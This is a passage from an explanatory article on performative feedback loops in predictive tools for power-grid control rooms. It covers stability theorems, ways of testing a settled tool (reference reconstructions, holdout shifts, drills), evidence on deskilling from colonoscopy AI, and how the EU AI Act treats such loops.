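The theorem requires a bounded loss but assumes nothing about people's response, which may be strong or jump at a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo give the example of schools in Wisconsin, which step in when a pupil's predicted score falls below a cut-off, and pupils' chances of graduating jump at that score. The 2026 hardness result does not apply to the theorem because it concerns finding a single stable model.

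Farina and Perdomo's result extends to several systems that affect one another, such as separate tools for congestion and voltage. It requires only that each tool use a no-regret algorithm. Earlier work required the squares of εβ/γ for all the systems to sum to less than 1. Three tools with a value of 0.6 each fail this test, since 3 × 0.36 = 1.08.

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. If the margins and settings range from 5 to 25 percent, the bound for fitting all past data is 400(ln T + 1)/T. After ten years of quarterly retraining (T = 40), the bound is 47, which allows a typical error almost 7 points larger than necessary.

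Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, address this problem with an algorithm that repeatedly narrows the range of candidate models. The number of deployments grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the required precision, so halving the tolerated error adds only a few deployments per parameter. They also prove that, when the required precision is high, no method can do much better in the worst case.

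### What a stable mixture means for a crew

Randomly switching between models is easier to accept in a school that scores thousands of pupils than in a control room. A crew could find the tool holding 10 percent on Monday and 18 percent on Tuesday under the same conditions. Operators would discuss the difference, and their response on Tuesday might depend on what they saw on Monday, whereas the result about mixtures assumes no such dependence.

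The equal mixture of 10 and 18 also shows how little stability can require. With a response of 4 + 0.6θ, the crew leaves 10 percent when the tool holds 10 and 14.8 percent when it holds 18. Apart from the crew's scatter, the mixture's average squared error is 5.12, while the best single margin for the same data, 12.4, has an error of 5.76. The mixture is therefore performatively stable, even though 18 is far from 10, the crew's only stable margin.

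If the response is weak enough, engineers can avoid switching between models. In their work on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo define a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture, which their algorithm produces. They prove that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of such a mixture gives a single stable model, so engineers could release one fixed version at the end. The mixture of 10 and 18 isn't of this stronger kind, and its average, 14, isn't stable. The algorithm still has to deploy a series of trial models first, and engineers would need to approve each of them in advance.

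For crews that remember earlier models, Farina and Perdomo proved a version of the no-regret result in which no single model would have had a much lower average loss on the data produced by the whole sequence of deployed models. But this comparison uses data already logged, and the crew might have behaved quite differently if engineers had deployed one fixed model from the start. The theorem also allows the models to keep changing for as long as engineers retrain.

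A lower average loss can come with worse protection. In the alarm example where every crew acts at a forecast of 95 or higher, fitting only the latest log makes the crew act every other round, and every forecast is off by 20 points. Fitting the whole log gives forecasts of 100, 80, 90, 93.3 and 95, after which they stay close to 95. The average squared error falls from 400 to about 75, but the crew acts in only one round out of four, so the line reaches its full rating in three rounds out of four instead of two.

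The runaway crew shows that a sequence of retrainings can pass the no-regret test while the plant becomes less safe. Fitting the whole log each quarter lowers the margin from 8 percent to about 5.4 percent over 40 retrainings. No single margin would have fitted those ten years of data noticeably better than the sequence did, and the crew's average correction stays below one percentage point throughout.

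## Testing a settled system for faults its own data do not show

The standard check for stability is to refit the model on current data and see whether the refit does better. The margin tool passes this check with a margin of 10 percent, although the right margin is 15 percent according to the engineering study.

The check can also pass a tool whose margin is still changing. Chance alone moves the result of a refit on 240 shifts by about 0.19 points, so engineers have to ignore changes of that size. But the distance to the stable margin is the change divided by 1 − b, so the check is weakest for crews that follow the tool most closely. If a refit changes the margin by 0.2 points, the tool is half a point from its stable margin when b = 0.6 and 2 points away when b = 0.9.

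### Faults that leave the refit unchanged

A much better model may exist that nobody has deployed. The log collected at a setting of 10 percent shows only how the crew behaves at that setting, not at 18.3 percent, which would put 15 percent on the line if the crew kept responding as before. Refitting compares candidates only on data produced under the current model, so repeating it would not reveal the better setting.

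The label may also be wrong, even if it records a real outcome instead of an operator's decision. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of a patient whose risk is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the predicted risk, a stable score might be 30 percent. Suppose a score of 60 percent would trigger full treatment. A score of 30 percent then triggers half of it, which lowers the risk from 50 percent to 30. Patients' outcomes then match the score, so refitting on them returns 30 percent every time. The correct untreated risk, 50 percent, would have triggered five-sixths of the full treatment and lowered the risk to about 17 percent.

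Finally, the tool may fail in a condition so rare that the log barely contains it, or doesn't contain it at all.

### What a low override rate can mean

A reviewer might hope that operators would catch such faults and override the tool. But few overrides can mean either that the tool is good or that the operators have stopped checking it. If operators override only proposals that really are wrong, the override rate is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that operators catch. These two invented control rooms have the same override rate:

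| | Good tool, attentive crews | Poor tool, deferential crews |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that are wrong | 2% | 20% |
| Share of wrong proposals that crews catch | All | One in ten |
| Proposals that crews override | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong proposals that crews carry out | 0% | 18% |

In the second room, the wrong proposals that crews carry out also enter the log as correct labels, and the next version learns from them.

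Engineers can tell the rooms apart by checking a random sample of accepted proposals against reference outcomes. In the second room, 18 of every 98 accepted proposals are wrong. If engineers check 20 of them, the chance that all 20 are right is below 2 percent. Checking overridden proposals would not distinguish the rooms, because the operators were right to override them in both.

### One decision in ten thousand

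Suppose that in one decision out of 10,000, a neighbouring line is out for repair and the line in the margin example needs 60 percent of its rating free. The tool holds 10 as usual, so it is off by 50 points. Averaged over all the decisions, this adds

50² ÷ 10,000 = 0.25

to the mean squared error. If ordinary variation has a variance of 9, the total rises from 9 to 9.25. The same rise would occur if the standard deviation of ordinary shifts went from 3 points to 3.04. Refitting wouldn't help either, because the rare case moves the average by only 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.005 points.

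This calculation assumes that the log contains the rare case and the right answer to it. With one decision per shift and 240 shifts per quarter, a given quarter's log has about a 2.4 percent chance of containing such a case. Engineers would need roughly 30,000 decisions, or 31 years of data, for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

If the case does occur and the crew overrides the tool, it would stand out in that quarter's log, raising the mean squared error from 9 to about 19. An engineer might investigate it, or delete it as a typing error. If the crew instead accepts the tool's 10 percent, the log would show no error for that case, even though it was the most dangerous decision of the decade.

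Averages hide this kind of fault, so engineers should report errors separately for each operating condition. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, describes a monitoring framework for hospital models that tracks performance in specific subgroups instead of overall. On a grid, the subgroups could be planned outages, storms, and days when a large generator is unavailable. Engineers would still need to get enough cases with trustworthy answers in each group.

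### Reference outcomes

Reference outcomes come first among the tests because the others are hard to interpret without them. To reconstruct one for a past decision about a margin, an engineer could:

1. take the measurements logged just before the tool made its proposal;
2. remove the crew's action and recalculate the power flows that would have followed;
3. find the smallest margin that would have kept every line within its limits, including after the failure of any one piece of equipment;
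4. compare that margin with what the tool held and what the crew left.

A few reconstructions are enough to find a large systematic fault. If the correct margin varies around 15 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of four reconstructed decisions has a standard error of 1.5 points. A tool that holds a 10 percent margin would be more than three standard errors too low. Detecting a one-point fault at two standard errors would take about 36 reconstructions.

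The main drawback of reconstructing decisions is that it takes the time of engineers who know the network well. If they reconstruct only decisions that led to trouble, they will overestimate the tool's faults and never examine decisions that went well by luck. They could reconstruct a random sample of ordinary decisions and every decision made in a rare condition, and keep the two sets of results separate. Engineers shouldn't see the tool's proposal before they reconstruct a decision, since it could anchor them just as it anchors the crew.

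Reconstructions also depend on a model of the network, which may be out of date or share data with the tool. If both use the same incorrect line rating, the reconstruction will repeat the tool's error.

### Shifts and desks without the tool

Engineers can also withhold the tool from some shifts or desks and compare the results. The statistical methods for this come mostly from medicine. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a randomly chosen part of the population for whom nobody calculates a risk score. Doctors treat these patients according to ordinary best practice, and researchers fit the next version of the score to their data alone.

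Let f(x) be the probability of a bad outcome for a patient with features x when no score is in use, and g(x) the probability when a score guides treatment. As with EuroSCORE2, doctors need f, but the records of scored patients show g. The difference between f and g grows as the score prompts more effective treatment. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a holdout set, because the score influenced who went untreated, and rejected proposals in a control room have the same flaw.

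Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors don't prescribe it to everyone. If researchers refitted the score to all patients, the women at highest risk would look safer than they are because many of them had taken aspirin. Using a holdout set avoids this, but doctors allocate aspirin less accurately to the women in it, and more of them develop the condition.

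The set should therefore be large enough to give an accurate model, but no larger. An invented control-room example shows how to balance the two. Suppose there are 1,000 shifts before the next update. Each shift without the tool costs 4 units in extra work and risk. A model fitted to n such shifts has a mean squared error of 9 ÷ n, and each remaining shift costs one unit per squared point of error. The total is

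4n + (1,000 − n) × 9 ÷ n.

The total is lowest, about 370 units, with 47 held-out shifts. With 10 it is 931, mostly from the poor model, and with 200 it is 836, mostly from shifts without the tool. If there were 4,000 shifts before the update, the best number to hold out would only double, to 95. A system that makes fewer decisions therefore has to hold out a larger share of them.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues analysed the general problem, including drift in the true risk between updates. They proved that holdout sets can keep the total cost from growing faster than N^(2/3) for a population of N, so a population a thousand times as large would have about a hundred times the cost. A method that leaves a lasting bias in the score harms the whole population, so its cost grows in proportion to N. They therefore argue that refusing to use a holdout set can be the less ethical choice. The proof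 relies on simplifying assumptions, including that a more accurate score leads to better interventions, which would not hold for a crew that ignores the tool.

Whether a holdout exposes a fault in a control-room tool depends on the label. In the alarm example, shifts without the tool would show that the line peaks at 100 percent of its rating when nobody acts, a peak that does not appear in the log when the tool succeeds. In the margin example, the crew would leave 10 percent with or without the settled tool. An engineer comparing the two groups would find no difference and might conclude that the tool was harmless, even though both groups left the line 5 points short. A holdout removes the tool's influence on the labels but does not correct the operators' own mistakes.

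An operator who has used a tool for three years also keeps the habits formed with it when an engineer switches it off for a night. Holdout shifts therefore measure what the crew does now without the tool, which is useful for planning outages but isn't the same as f. A separate desk that never receives the tool would come closer to f, although its lines would still carry power displaced by decisions at the other desks.

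The main risk is that a held-out shift coincides with an emergency the tool would have helped prevent. Engineers can reduce this risk by letting the tool run silently and keeping the ordinary alarms and protection equipment in service. They should also decide in advance who may switch the tool back on, and record when that happens. Otherwise, the hardest shifts will disappear from the holdout set.

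### Small planned changes

Planned changes can show whether operators' response has shifted since engineers first measured it. Suppose the settled tool holds 12 percent instead of 10 in randomly chosen shifts. If the slope b is still 0.6, the crew will leave 11.2 percent on those shifts. If the crew leaves 11.6, b has risen to 0.8, and the crew follows the tool more closely than before. Engineers can't detect this from the ordinary log, because a crew with either slope leaves 10 percent when the tool holds 10.

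Small changes are safe but give weak evidence. If twelve crews each work ten shifts at each of two settings 2 points apart, the standard error of b is about 0.19, which is too large to tell 0.6 from 0.8. Four such trials reduce it to about 0.10, so a year of quarterly trials would probably be enough to detect the difference.

The tool's usual loss is a misleading measure of the change. When the tool holds 12 percent, the crew trims 0.8 points, which adds 0.64 to the mean squared disagreement with the crew and makes the trial version look worse than the settled one. But the change brings the line 1.2 points closer to the study's figure of 15 for the right margin. Another recent study, *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), proposes intervention tests for detecting whether predictions change outcomes, and warns that a model deployed to maximise accuracy may prescribe too much or too little care.

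Some detection methods require changes that no control room would accept. Fybish and Susnjak describe CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which can distinguish drift caused by the model from other drift. The method involves deliberately misclassifying some cases, which they say may be infeasible or unethical. Engineers on a live network can vary a margin between two approved values, but they can't knowingly issue a false alarm or suppress a real one.

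A model that changes people's behaviour also makes that behaviour harder to learn from. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model trained on a sample of people works in the wider population when either group may react to its predictions. Their upper bound on the error grows with m/n, the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to the model. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted while everyone else does the opposite. A control room could come close to this worst case if it tried a tool on a desk whose crews had volunteered and then extended it to crews who had not.

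Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the bound with records of 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, or 3 percent, had changed in at least one recorded feature. For a model refitted to these data, the bound guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the loss is at most 0.3 higher than the loss measured in training. Only 0.01 of this comes from the limited sample size, and the other 0.29 from the change in people's data. A model that gives everyone a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69 on the same scale, so the guarantee is loose even for a large sample that barely changed. They call the exercise an illustration because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable.

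A second exercise simulated sending between 1 and 50 percent of job seekers to training programmes that always led to a job. The more people the programmes helped, the weaker the guarantee became. An agency that wants to help people would still choose the larger programme, but it should expect to know less about how its model will perform.

With only a dozen crews, the formula that Rodemann and colleagues use to estimate the share of the wider population that will react gives an imprecise answer. If 3 of 12 crews change their behaviour after an update, the estimate is 25 percent, but its upper limit at 95 percent confidence is 46 percent. If the same share changes in each of four updates, the limit falls to 35 percent. These figures are rough because the formula relies on a large-sample approximation, and the same twelve crews observed four times don't count as 48 independent ones. They still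 support Rodemann and colleagues' advice to keep the initial model for use outside the sample and to use all the later data to estimate how people react. For a control room, this means archiving the first version of the tool and the log from before anyone used it.

### Drills with the tool off

Simulator drills can supply the rare cases that the log lacks. Engineers can stage the outage of the neighbouring line as often as they like, calculate the right margin in advance, and switch the tool off to see whether the crew finds that margin. They can then repeat the drill with the tool on. They can also make the tool propose a wrong margin and measure the share of errors that operators catch, which can't be calculated from the override rate alone.

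Drills are better at showing that a crew can't handle a condition than at proving that it can. Even if 60 independent drills produce no failures, engineers can rule out only failure rates above about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To reach 60, twelve crews would each have to come off shift for five drills, and drills by the same crew aren't fully independent. Crews who know that a drill is coming may also pay more attention than they would on an ordinary night.

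Repeated drills can also show whether skills are fading, if the crews did the same drills before they had the tool. The best field evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor withdraws the camera.

Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI software and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 such procedures. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of procedures before and 22.4 percent after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after statistical adjustment for other differences.

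The researchers told The Hospitalist that a decline in detection rates in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, pointed to a real change in behaviour. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that nobody assigned the procedures at random, and that seasonal variation, a changing mix of patients or an existing trend could explain the result. Chance may also have contributed, since the decline was stronger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, and unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

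A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

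| | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software. Their results after using it were about the same as before, once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors. The experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly at any stage. Six of the 13 doctors got worse between the first and last stages, five got better and two stayed about the same.

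This doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23, almost as large as the drop in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last stage. These doctors also had an average of about 17 months between the first and last stages, so improvement through ordinary practice could have masked a loss of skill. The two studies counted different kinds of growth.

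Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once the software is gone. That would help little during a control room outage, because the operators, like the Polish doctors, would have been using the tool until recently and would not have months to recover.

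It is also unclear whether a loss of unaided skill matters if people do better with the tool. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that AI still finds more cancers overall, but warned that a biased system without supervision could make mistakes on a massive scale. For a grid, the answer depends partly on how often the tool is unavailable and whether it fails in the conditions operators no longer practise handling. Nobody appears to have run a comparable before-and-after trial with grid operators. Colonoscopy is a visual search that one doctor repeats many times a week, so the size of any effect in a control room could be quite different.

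### How much testing a tool needs

Running all these tests on every tool would be expensive. Fybish and Susnjak offer a matrix for setting priorities, which rates a model low, medium or high on two scales. Performative strength is how much deploying the model changes the data engineers later use to train or evaluate it. Performative impact is how severe the consequences of that change are. A hurricane forecast can save many lives but rates low on both scales, because it doesn't alter the hurricane.

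Each of the nine combinations of strength and impact has an example. A music recommender has medium strength and low impact, and a credit score is high on both. None of the examples comes from infrastructure. The closest is a risk score that judges consult when deciding on bail. It is rated medium in strength, because the judge makes the final decision, but high in impact. An advisory tool in a control room has a similar structure.

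The ratings lead to three zones:

- If strength is low and impact is low or medium, engineers should monitor for outside changes and can otherwise retrain as usual.
- If strength is medium or high but impact is low, automated retraining is acceptable.
- If impact is high, whatever the strength, governance comes before automation, and engineers should avoid retraining that nobody examines.

These written definitions don't cover medium or high strength with medium impact, the ratings given to online shopping recommendations and surge pricing. Fybish and Susnjak, who assigned those ratings, also acknowledge that placing a model in the matrix is subjective. For the margin tool, a reviewer who looked only at the settled log would see corrections that average zero and might rate the impact as low, which would permit automatic retraining. A reviewer who had read the engineering study would rate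 it as high. Reviewers therefore need reference outcomes before they rate a system as well as afterwards.

### What the law and official guidance require

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go into service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs to later operations, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. The Act's high-risk uses include safety components in the management of road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

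These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 15(4) leaves engineers and reviewers to decide how to measure a feedback loop, how large a loop is acceptable, and which tests would show that a mitigation works. It also doesn't define "continue to learn". A model that updates itself after every shift clearly does, but a developer could argue that a tool engineers refit and release once a quarter does not, although the mathematics of the loop is the same. It is unclear whether "biased" covers a tool that leaves every line 5 points short. The Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure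 or people, so a tool that only advises on congestion may fall outside the list.

Under Article 43, a change doesn't trigger a new official assessment if the developer specified it in advance at the first one. A developer could specify quarterly refitting in this way, and the tool could then drift from 20 percent to 10 without another assessment unless the plan also limited the margin. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues similarly warned that American rules for medical software could let bias from updating go undetected. Article 14 requires developers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many wrong proposals they catch.

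In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and several partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on using AI in the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. They ask operators of critical infrastructure to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and maintain human oversight and fail-safes. The principles are general, so each company still has to decide which reference outcomes to collect and how often to run drills.

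Leyli-abadi and colleagues, whose team includes people from grid and railway operators, conclude that the AI Act and the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI still need to be adapted to critical systems. In their framework, a regulatory officer checks decisions against performance indicators. If those indicators measured only prediction error and override rates, the margin tool would pass at 10 percent.
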